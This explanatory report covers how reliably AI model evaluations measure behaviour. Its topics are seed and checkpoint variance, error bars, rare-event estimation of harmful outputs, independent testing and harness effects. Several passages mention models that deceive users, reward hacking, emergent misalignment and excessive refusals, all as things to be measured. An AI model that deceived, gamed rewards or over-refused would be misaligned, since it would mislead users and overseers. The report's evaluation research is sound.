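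Similarity to an earlier product is weak evidence of how a machine-learning model will behave. The ten retinopathy models differed only in their random seed, yet they did not all perform alike on a new camera. A new device usually differs from its predicate far more than those models differed from each other. In 66% of the summaries that Li and colleagues analysed, companies mentioned major changes to the algorithm or software features.

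Outside data also cost money. A company has to protect patients' privacy, pay doctors to label the cases and persuade each hospital to take part. A prospective study adds months of waiting for new patients, which may be why multi-site testing became more common in the summaries while prospective testing did not.

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that companies get little in return for this expense. Investors in start-ups put more weight on FDA clearance than on evidence of benefit, and insurers' payment rules cover cleared devices whether or not they improve patients' health. Most models score lower on external data, so a company that publishes an external test may look worse than a competitor that doesn't. Buyers could change this by demanding results from outside sites, but Hussein and colleagues found that published advice to hospitals gave less attention to evaluating third-party products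 than to developing and monitoring models. They add that much of the advice assumes resources that smaller hospitals lack.

Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may push companies to launch too early. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in their study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Investor pressure could explain this difference, but it would also appear if those companies sold more hardware.

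### How regulators and industry respond

Healthcare Brew (2025) asked the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, about the recall study. A spokesperson said that the agency "is not able to confirm" the figures. Lee and colleagues used the FDA's public records, so other researchers can check the count, though they might classify some of the validation studies differently.

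Abulibdeh and colleagues criticise the FDA but offer a stronger defence of it. They accept that a lack of published evidence does not prove that oversight is deficient, because the FDA also requires manufacturers to report problems and has monitoring that the public can't see. They object that doctors and hospitals can't judge a device from evidence they can't see.

Industry has argued that, for generative devices, monitoring can replace some testing before sale and strict rules could delay useful products. These arguments have some force against requiring prospective trials for every device, but much less against Wu and colleagues' proposal that public summaries must give details of the test sites. Companies already know where they tested and which of those hospitals supplied training data, so publishing both facts would take them very little work.

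## Can fine-tuning seeds and checkpoints stand in for repeating frontier training?

The maker of a medical image classifier can afford to repeat its fine-tuning, but each complete repeat of a flagship model's training would cost a frontier developer as much as the original run.

Leading developers rarely publish how much computation pretraining takes, but open models allow a rough estimate. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used 23,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train 20 language models of about a billion parameters, or 1,150 hours each. Each model trained on roughly 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 13 billion parameters and trained on 5 trillion tokens. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so this model needed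 about 650 times as much, or 750,000 GPU-hours on similar hardware. Nine repeats would take almost 7 million more, and 13 billion parameters is small by frontier standards.

Cheaper computing won't make frontier training easier to repeat if developers spend the savings on larger runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year. A company that could afford ten runs has a commercial reason to spend the money on one better model instead.

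Cheaper substitutes exist, but each leaves some of the randomness out or changes the model under test.

| Substitute | What varies | What stays fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning seeds | The order of the fine-tuning examples and the initial values of any new weights | The pretrained model | One fine-tuning run per seed |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | The last adjustments to the weights in one run | The initial weights, the data order and nearly all of the training | Testing only, if the developer saved the checkpoints |
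| Smaller models trained several times | Every random choice in training, and also the model's size | The type of data and the general method | Depends on size: at a tenth of the parameters and tokens, ten runs cost a tenth of one full run |

Fine-tuning is usually much cheaper than pretraining, but repeating it can also be expensive if it includes a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

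### Five pretraining runs with twenty fine-tunings each

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* contains the most direct test of whether fine-tuning seeds can substitute for repeated pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version of BERT (340 million parameters) five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times per task. The resulting 100 models per task let them separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

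One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, so the models performed about equally well on the usual test. In the stress test, the models rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". A model that associates doctors with men gives the sentence about the man a higher rating. The researchers measured the difference between the two ratings for many professions and correlated it with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models.

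A task about pronouns gave similar results. Across seeds, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with gender statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing only the seeds made about as much difference as changing the type of model.

D'Amour and colleagues used an F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, to find out how much the pretraining run mattered. Each group was the 20 models fine-tuned from one pretrained model. F is close to 1 if the pretraining run makes no difference, and it was 9.66 for the gender correlation on the similarity task.

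An F value is easier to interpret as a share of the variance. Let σ_p² be the variance that comes from the pretraining run and σ_f² the variance that comes from the fine-tuning seed. With 20 models per group,

F ≈ 1 + 20 × σ_p²/σ_f².

An F of 9.66 therefore gives a ratio of 8.66/20, or 0.43, so the pretraining run accounts for about 30% of the total variance (0.43/1.43). The same calculation gives very different shares for other results in the paper. The last four rows come from the sentence-pair task that McCoy and colleagues used to fine-tune their 100 copies of BERT.

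| Measured behaviour | F | Approximate share of variance from the pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity task, agreement with people | 5.66 | 19% |
| Similarity task, gender correlation | 9.66 | 30% |
| Pronoun task, accuracy | 48.98 | 71% |
| Pronoun task, gender correlation | 7.91 | 26% |
| Sentence pairs, familiar types of text | 1.71 | 3% |
| Sentence pairs, unfamiliar types of text | 20.18 | 49% |
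| Sentence pairs, misleading word overlap (HANS) | 4.95 | 16% |
| Sentence pairs, spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% |

These shares are rough because they come from only five pretraining runs. Even if the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the 30% share is about 10% to 80%. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that their data probably don't meet the assumptions of a formal F-test.

Still, a developer who used only fine-tuning seeds would probably understate the spread. The standard deviation would be about a sixth too low with a share of 30%, and nearly half too low with 71%. No standard correction exists, because the share depends on the behaviour. It even differed between two versions of the ordinary sentence-pair test, on which all 100 models scored within about a point of one another.

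A larger problem is that all the fine-tuned models may cluster around an unusual value. If a developer fine-tunes one pretrained model with n seeds, the variance of the average result is

σ_p² + σ_f²/n.

Adding fine-tuning seeds shrinks σ_f²/n, the variance from fine-tuning, but doesn't change σ_p², the variance from pretraining. For the gender correlation on the similarity task, four complete training runs would estimate the pipeline's average more precisely than any number of fine-tuning seeds on one pretrained model.

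Fine-tuning seeds are more useful for predicting the next version of a product if the developer plans to build it on the same pretrained model. The pretraining seed then won't change, so the relevant spread is the one among fine-tuning runs. That spread can also expose real differences in behaviour. Among 20 fine-tunings of a single pretrained BERT, the main pattern of disagreement in similarity ratings was partly about stereotypes, and models at one extreme treated "man" and "nurse" as contradictory.

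The five pretrained models also differed before any fine-tuning. Their overall scores on StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped completions to other sensible ones, differed by up to 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020 had a smaller spread, even though they differed in size, architecture and training data.

### What 25 copies of BERT add

Sellam and colleagues had 25 pretraining runs of the smaller BERT, which gave them a much better basis for judging how much pretraining matters. For the gender-bias test described earlier, they trained five pronoun classifiers on each pretrained model, using a different seed for each classifier. Some of the wide spread in bias came from the classifiers' seeds, but the researchers attribute a large part to the pretraining seed.

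The study kept BERT's own weights fixed and trained only a small two-layer network on top, which limited how much the later training stage could affect bias. The result confirms that pretraining seeds can have large effects on bias, but the relative effects of the two stages may differ in ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model.

Fine-tuning also took much less computing time than pretraining in this work. Each pretraining run took about 1,728 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Fine-tuning one pretrained model for the standard language tests took about 208 GPU-hours and 8 TPU-hours, including searching for good settings and repeating each task five times.

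Repeating a run later is hard even for researchers with enough money. The 25 copies of BERT used slightly different settings from Google's original, and the original training text was no longer available in exactly the same form. The original performed within the range of the copies on most tasks, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. A frontier developer who wants comparable repeats, even at a smaller scale, should therefore preserve the data and code from the original run.

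### Using the last checkpoints

Checkpoints are attractive because developers save them anyway. Heineman and colleagues use them to estimate a benchmark's noise because they consider retraining large models with new seeds too expensive. They score the last n checkpoints of one run and divide the standard deviation of the scores by their mean to get the relative noise. For example, if five checkpoints score 60.2%, 61.0%, 60.5%, 59.8% and 60.5%, the mean is 60.4% and the standard deviation is 0.44 points, so the relative noise is 0.7%.

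They checked this measure against repeated runs of their one-billion-parameter models, ten differing only in initial weights and ten only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores moved more between checkpoints also varied more between runs. A straight line relating the two accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks when initial weights varied (R² = 0.82) and 86% when data order varied (R² = 0.86).

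The researchers then applied the measure to the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Only the 1-billion-parameter model had repeated runs, so using checkpoints to estimate seed noise in the 32-billion-parameter model assumes that the relationship holds at more than 30 times the size.

A high R² also doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equally large. If seeds always caused three times as much variation as checkpoints, R² would be 1, but a developer who used the checkpoint figure as the seed figure would underestimate seed variation by a factor of three. Measuring the ratio on small models would help if the ratio stays the same as models grow.

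The number of test questions could explain part of the correlation. Scores on a benchmark with 100 questions are noisier than scores on one with 10,000, both across seeds and across neighbouring checkpoints. Variation between checkpoints could therefore be used to predict which benchmarks are noisy, but not to tell whether the models really differ. The study's benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and code, so the correlations are not evidence about stereotypes, refusals or misconduct.

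Heineman and colleagues find that 20 checkpoints are usually enough to estimate noise to within 20% of the value measured with 30. The 20 are a sample of the same 30, which partly explains the close agreement. More checkpoints from one run would give a steadier estimate of that run's noise but would add no independent runs.

### Why late checkpoints can't show another solution

Late in training, developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero, so the weights change less and less. Suppose a run of the eye-screening pipeline learned to rely on small bleeds long before its last 30 checkpoints. Those checkpoints will probably all rely on bleeds, with slightly different scores, so comparing them is unlikely to reveal that another seed would have produced a model that relies on yellowish deposits.

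Researchers often picture training as a descent through a landscape in which height represents the model's error. Separate pretraining runs tend to finish in different valleys. Kim and colleagues found evidence of this when they averaged the weights of two separately pretrained models. The averaged model scored 35% across three multiple-choice tests on which guessing would give about 33%, while individual models scored between 56% and 59%. If both models had been in the same valley, the averaged model, which lies halfway between them, should have worked reasonably well.

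The failure of weight averaging doesn't by itself prove that the models behave differently. Averaging would also fail for two networks that perform the same calculation with their internal units in a different order. Better evidence is that averaging the models' predictions improved performance. Averaging identical predictions would change nothing, so the models must have made partly different mistakes.

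Fine-tuned models are often closer together. When Kim and colleagues further trained several copies of a language model on mathematical text, averaging their weights worked slightly better than averaging their predictions. But fine-tuning runs don't always end in the same valley. For example, McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT fell into two groups. Fine-tuning with new seeds can therefore reveal a different solution, while the last checkpoints of a single run probably can't.

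### How far do small models predict large ones?

Of these substitutes, only training small models several times varies everything a new seed would change. Kim and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, with five runs in each condition. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

| What varied | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
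| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

The loss was about 3.6, so even the largest of these figures is only about 0.2% of it. If initial weights and data order had independent, additive effects, varying both would give a standard deviation of 0.0105. The measured figure was lower, which fits Jordan's finding that a tiny change to training can produce nearly as much variation as an entirely new seed. But with five runs, the true value behind 0.0082 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.024, so the three conditions may not differ at all.

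Loss on unseen text is a held-out score, so similar losses across runs don't rule out underspecification. A developer who repeats small runs also needs to compare how the resulting models behave.

Results from small models may also not transfer to large ones. Heineman and colleagues studied this for decisions about training data. Using models trained on 25 collections of text, they checked how often smaller models ranked two collections in the same order as billion-parameter models did. The small models were more reliable on benchmarks where scores differed a lot between collections and little between checkpoints. The ratio of these two differences accounted for 63% of the variation in reliability between benchmarks. This finding is useful for choosing tests, but it concerns the average effect of the data. A small model could predict that effect well without predicting how much large models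 vary between seeds.

Small models can also fail a test so completely that no differences show between them. Heineman and colleagues report that models with up to a billion parameters score at chance when they have to pick a lettered option. Ten larger models might include some that can do the task and some that can't. Conversely, small models may learn a skill only with some seeds, while large ones learn it every time. Instability may also appear only above a certain size, a question that PolyPythias left open.

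It is hard to keep the pipeline the same at every size because the best settings can depend on the number of parameters, as Kim and colleagues found. When they took the best strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from a 150-million-parameter model and used it for larger ones, performance no longer improved steadily with size. A developer must either train the small model with the large model's settings, in which case it represents the large model badly, or tune the small model separately, in which case the two pipelines differ in more than size.

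### Differences in behaviour between fine-tuning seeds

Fine-tuning seeds can affect scores a good deal even when nearly all the weights stay fixed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained three Greek reasoning models with different seeds, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The usual error bar for their benchmark, which covers the random choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. They put the variation from training at roughly twice that, although three seeds give only a crude estimate.

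The damage was concentrated in a few behaviours. On logic questions, the three runs scored 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0. In one comparison, the share of true statements that the model labelled true fell from 84.7% to 17.3% when the seed changed. It started answering "unknown" instead, while its results on the other two types of statement hardly changed. An auditor who saw only the average score could easily mistake this for a small general loss of ability.

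Later training can remove such a defect. In the same project, reinforcement learning cut the share of answers missing the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%. The spread measured after one stage of fine-tuning may therefore differ greatly from the spread among finished models, so a developer should also repeat the later stages if it can afford to.

Excessive refusals and harmfulness scores also varied between fine-tuning seeds in the small Qwen and Llama models described earlier. The differences were large enough to affect a comparison between two models, though they come from few seeds and from models much smaller than frontier models.

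Recent studies of emergent misalignment provide more evidence about training data and the original model than about seeds. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for fine-tuning runs that learned a narrow task equally well but stayed better behaved on other topics. They changed the learning schedule in several ways and found no strong examples. If no such runs exist, the problem is closer to a structural failure than to underspecification, and new seeds won't fix it. But they searched on only one narrow fine-tuning task, so they may have missed some.

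Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The outcome therefore depends partly on the starting model, which a developer holds fixed when changing only the fine-tuning seed. The study doesn't show how much a new pretraining run would change the outcome, but it gives a reason to suspect that fine-tuning seeds miss some of the variation that repeating pretraining would reveal.

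Small changes to the data may matter more than the seed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, then seemed to recover almost at once when trained on a few well-behaved examples. The quick recovery depended on superficial features of the data. Once the researchers evened these out without changing the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Ten seeds with the original data would all have shared those features and could have produced the same misleading result.

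The choice of measure can also hide differences between runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tracks eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. If one seed produced a model that deceives users in 10% of tests and never gives dangerous advice, and another produced a model with the opposite pattern, an overall misalignment rate would not distinguish them. According to the paper, such rates also depend on the questions, the judge that scores the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as bad, so a developer has to keep all three fixed when comparing seeds.

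The same reasoning applies to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the intended task. Which tricks it discovers may depend on which attempts it happens to make during reinforcement learning, so a model from the next run may find one that the tested model missed.

### What no substitute has been shown to capture

None of these methods has been shown to measure how much a frontier model's behaviour would change if its developer repeated all of its training. Showing this would require comparing the method's results with several full training runs, and the methods are meant to avoid that expense. The repeated runs that support the checkpoint method used models with a billion parameters, and the experiment that separated pretraining from fine-tuning used models with 340 million.

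Rare failures are especially hard to measure without repeating the full training run. If one full run in 20 would produce a model that deceives its users, a developer with a single pretrained model can't estimate that rate by fine-tuning it a thousand times, because all thousand models would share whatever that pretraining run did or didn't instil. Repeating the full process with small models may not reveal the rate either, since they may lack the ability to deceive at all.

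Developers could still learn much more by repeating the BERT design at several sizes. Five pretraining runs at one billion parameters and five at three billion would take about 58,000 GPU-hours, excluding fine-tuning and testing, if the number of tokens rose in proportion to size. That is less than a tenth of the estimate for one run of OLMo 2 13B. If pretraining's share of the variance in refusals or deception stayed roughly constant as models grew, developers would have some support for estimating that share in a frontier model. If the share rose with size, fine-tuning seeds would be less useful for the largest models, where developers need them most.

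Developers may eventually have a commercial reason to repeat pretraining. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of web text grows only about 3% a year, far more slowly than computing power. When they limited training to 200 million tokens, averaging the predictions of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave better results than they projected for a single model of any size. They also trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

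A developer who adopted this method would have several complete pretraining runs to compare at no extra training cost. The model trained to imitate them would still need its own tests, since it could behave differently from every model it learned from. So far the method has been tried only with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and it may not be worthwhile for a frontier developer with trillions of tokens to train on.

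## What does repeated sampling of one model show?

A language model often gives different answers to the same question. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two answers can diverge after a few words. This variation is easier to measure than variation across training runs or outside sites, because a tester only has to run the same test on the same model again.

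The wording of the prompts, the choice of questions, and the judge that marks the answers (often another language model) can also change a score without retraining. Asking the same questions again does not measure the effect of any of them.

### The error of an average score

Suppose a test has n questions and the model answers each one K times. Let x_i be the chance that this model answers question i correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

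variance = Var(x)/n + (average of x_i(1 − x_i))/(nK).

The variance of a model's average score has two parts. One comes from Var(x), which measures how much the chance of success differs between questions, and the other comes from the random draws within each question. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second part, while adding questions reduces both.

In Miller's example, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and the average of x_i(1 − x_i) 1/6. For a test of 500 questions, this gives:

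| Answers per question | Total answers | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | – | 1.3 |

Sampling four answers per question halves the variance, but even an unlimited number would remove only two-thirds of it. A tester who can collect 2,000 answers would do better to ask 2,000 different questions, which would lower the standard error to 1.1 points.

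Some testers instead set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test, it rounds the model's chance of answering each question correctly to 0 or 1. In the example, this raises Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, so the standard error is the same as for one random answer per question, and extra answers no longer reduce it. A temperature of zero can also change the average score. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the score rises from 67% to 75%, although users at the normal temperature would still get 67%.

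If the model answers a multiple-choice question in a single token, a tester can read the probability of the right answer directly, which removes the second part of the variance. This doesn't work when the model reasons before answering.

### Related questions

The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages, and a model that fails one of a group will often fail the others. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for related questions:

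clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If scores within groups tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the error grows.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

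This could matter a lot in a behaviour audit, a structured test of what a model tends to do. Suppose an auditor writes 20 scenarios, makes 50 variants of each, and finds misconduct in 10% of the 1,000 results. If the results were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points. If all the variants of a scenario always gave the same result, the standard error would be 6.7 points, because the auditor would have only 20 independent results.

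### Which questions the score is about

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report on this kind of analysis. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them.

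Benchmark accuracy is measured on a fixed set of questions, so its error comes only from the randomness in the model's answers. With 500 questions and four answers each, the standard error in Miller's example is 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.6 for generalized accuracy. The results can therefore show that one model is clearly better than another on the test itself without providing good evidence that it is better on similar questions. An audit will usually need the larger standard error because users ask their own questions.

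Keller and colleagues also analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it relies on more assumptions about how difficulty varies.

The method also shows where the variation comes from. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One task had questions about small tables of data, and the other had questions about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table task, results on the same question were more consistent, but results varied more between questions. Collecting more answers per question would therefore help more on the logic task, while adding questions would help more on the table task.

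NIST has also drafted voluntary advice on running automated benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying results beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

### Rewordings and judges

The wording of a request can matter far more than random variation between samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version and found that rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording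 most likely to produce a harmful answer. A tester who asked the original question 10,000 times would probably have seen no harmful answers.

Auditors should therefore include several wordings of each request and treat them as a group of related questions when calculating the error.

A judge's mistakes can be harder to deal with, because a consistent bias doesn't average out. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of answers, and the judge catches every case but also flags 1% of harmless answers. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true one, and more samples will make that figure more precise without correcting it. To find the error, people need to check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged answers.

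### Three successes in ten, then six

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

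Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the checkpoints differ, even though the observed success rate doubled from 30% to 60%. The 95% intervals, calculated with Wilson's method for small samples, are 11% to 60% for the first checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the second. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37, which means that if the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time.

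If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so the comparison could use more than 8 billion in total.

AISI had other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. This is also weak evidence, because even if the earlier checkpoint had failed all ten of ten attempts, the exact test would give p = 0.21. AISI also counts how many steps each attempt completes, which can reveal smaller differences than a count of full successes. Its charts show the range from the worst attempt to the best, but this range is not a confidence interval and tends to widen as attempts are added.

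A few attempts are more useful for showing that a model can do something at all. One genuine success is enough, and the first checkpoint had three. Failures are less informative, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

AISI resamples both tasks and runs to get error bands for its estimates of how long a cyber task a model can complete. The method is similar to the multi-bootstrap that Sellam and colleagues used on their copies of BERT, but AISI's "runs" are repeated attempts by one model, not training runs.

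### Behaviour too rare to sample

If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, a tester who samples 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 answers, by the same calculation as for failures among training runs. Estimating the rate takes many more. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, a model that answered a million such requests a day would give about 1,000 harmful answers daily.

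Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small models. When it always chose the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The random-sampling figures are very sensitive to errors by the judge that flags harmful answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests that a model always answered safely would still get at least one flag. Because only 17.9% of requests were flagged for Olmo, the judge's false alarms on that model were probably rarer than that.

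Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing so many answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, then draw answers from that version. Each harmful answer counts as p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q is its probability under the unsafe version. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of answers drawn, estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers.

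Suppose every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the model being tested. If 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, each counts as 1/1,000, and the estimated rate for the tested model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 answers to produce 50 harmful ones. In the experiments, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers.

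The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of a commercial model often lack. It also depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. Otherwise, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a few answers get enormous weights in the estimate, which becomes unstable or collapses. If half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the unsafe version almost never gives, most samples will contain none of that kind, and the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm rates far below one in 10,000, and some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

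A different approach uses a small test to forecast the worst result among many requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test request is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. They assume that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, where Q(n) is the probability exceeded by one request in n.

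For example, suppose one request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Using natural logarithms, −log Q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more falls of a third bring it to 2.05, so the forecast is that one request in 100,000 has at least a 13% chance.

In tests with up to 90,000 requests, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than the probability of getting any harmful answer.

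The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers did, but people trying to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail. Angell and colleagues also made successful forecasts, but they split their reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test data and the data they were predicting. That makes prediction easier than it would be for a new kind of request.

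Auditors without access to a model's weights face the same problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models use extreme amounts of computing resources, based only on their inputs and outputs. It tests the method on ten open models and two frontier models. The resulting probability applies to an explicit distribution of prompts that the method requires, and real users may send quite different prompts.

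### One set of weights

All these methods describe the model under test. As an estimate of what the training pipeline produces, a score from one model has another source of variance:

σ_r² + Var(x)/n + (average of x_i(1 − x_i))/(nK),

where σ_r² is the real variance between training runs. With 500 questions and four answers each, the standard error in Miller's example is 1.6 points. If the real standard deviation between runs is 2.7 points, the total error is 3.1, and even unlimited testing of one model can't bring it below 2.7.

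Repeated sampling would not have revealed the 7.7-point difference between seeds in the Greek reasoning study, because Kirouane and Petrocheilos had every model choose the most probable token at each step.

Comparing the two Mythos Preview checkpoints more thoroughly wouldn't measure the variance between training runs either. AISI describes the newer checkpoint as a later iteration of the same model, so a difference between them would show the effect of further development, not of a new seed.

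If a developer has models from several training runs, even small ones, it can divide the sampling between them. Drawing 1,000 answers from each of ten models takes about as much compute as drawing 10,000 from one. The rate for each model is less precise, but the comparison can show whether the rate depends on the training run.

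## What counts as an outside site for a general-purpose model?

A company can test eye-screening software at a hospital that supplied none of the training photographs. There is no obvious equivalent for a general-purpose chatbot, because people may use the same model to draft contracts in Nairobi and fix code in Osaka.

When a hospital serves as the outside site, its photographs are new to the developer. The developer didn't choose the hospital's cameras, patients or habits, and its staff gain nothing if the model passes. For a general-purpose model, each possible substitute for a hospital has some of these properties and lacks others.

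| Substitute | New data? | Conditions the developer didn't choose? | People with no stake in the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set held by someone else | Yes, until it leaks | Partly, since the questions are new but the format is often familiar | Yes, if the holder is independent |
| Other languages and groups of users | Often only translations of public questions | Yes | Depends on who runs the test |
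| Other tools and software around the model | Not necessarily | Yes | Depends on who runs the test |
| Independent evaluators | Only if they write or collect their own | Yes, if they have free access | Yes, unless the developer pays them or controls what they publish |
| Trial use by customers | Yes | Yes | Partly, since customers want a tool that works but the developer usually picks them |

Guaranteeing that test data are new to the model is harder here than in medicine. Frontier models train on public text, which may include published tests and their answers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, says that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. But an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there. Secrecy also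 makes the test harder for others to check. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute wants evaluators to be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, partly to keep it out of training data.

Testing by an outside organisation can be less independent than it looks. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's tests of its own model, objects that the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions, and an outside organisation that used the same evaluators would have the same problem.

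A customer trial can come closest to a hospital test. Suppose an insurer runs a model on 500 letters that its staff have already answered. The letters are new, nobody wrote them as a test, and the staff know what a good reply looks like. But the result is weak evidence of how well the model would work for any other use, and a developer who decides which customers get early access may choose enthusiastic ones.

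### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model can play them only through a harness, the software that shows the model each new game state, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember from earlier turns.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's flagship model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

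| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

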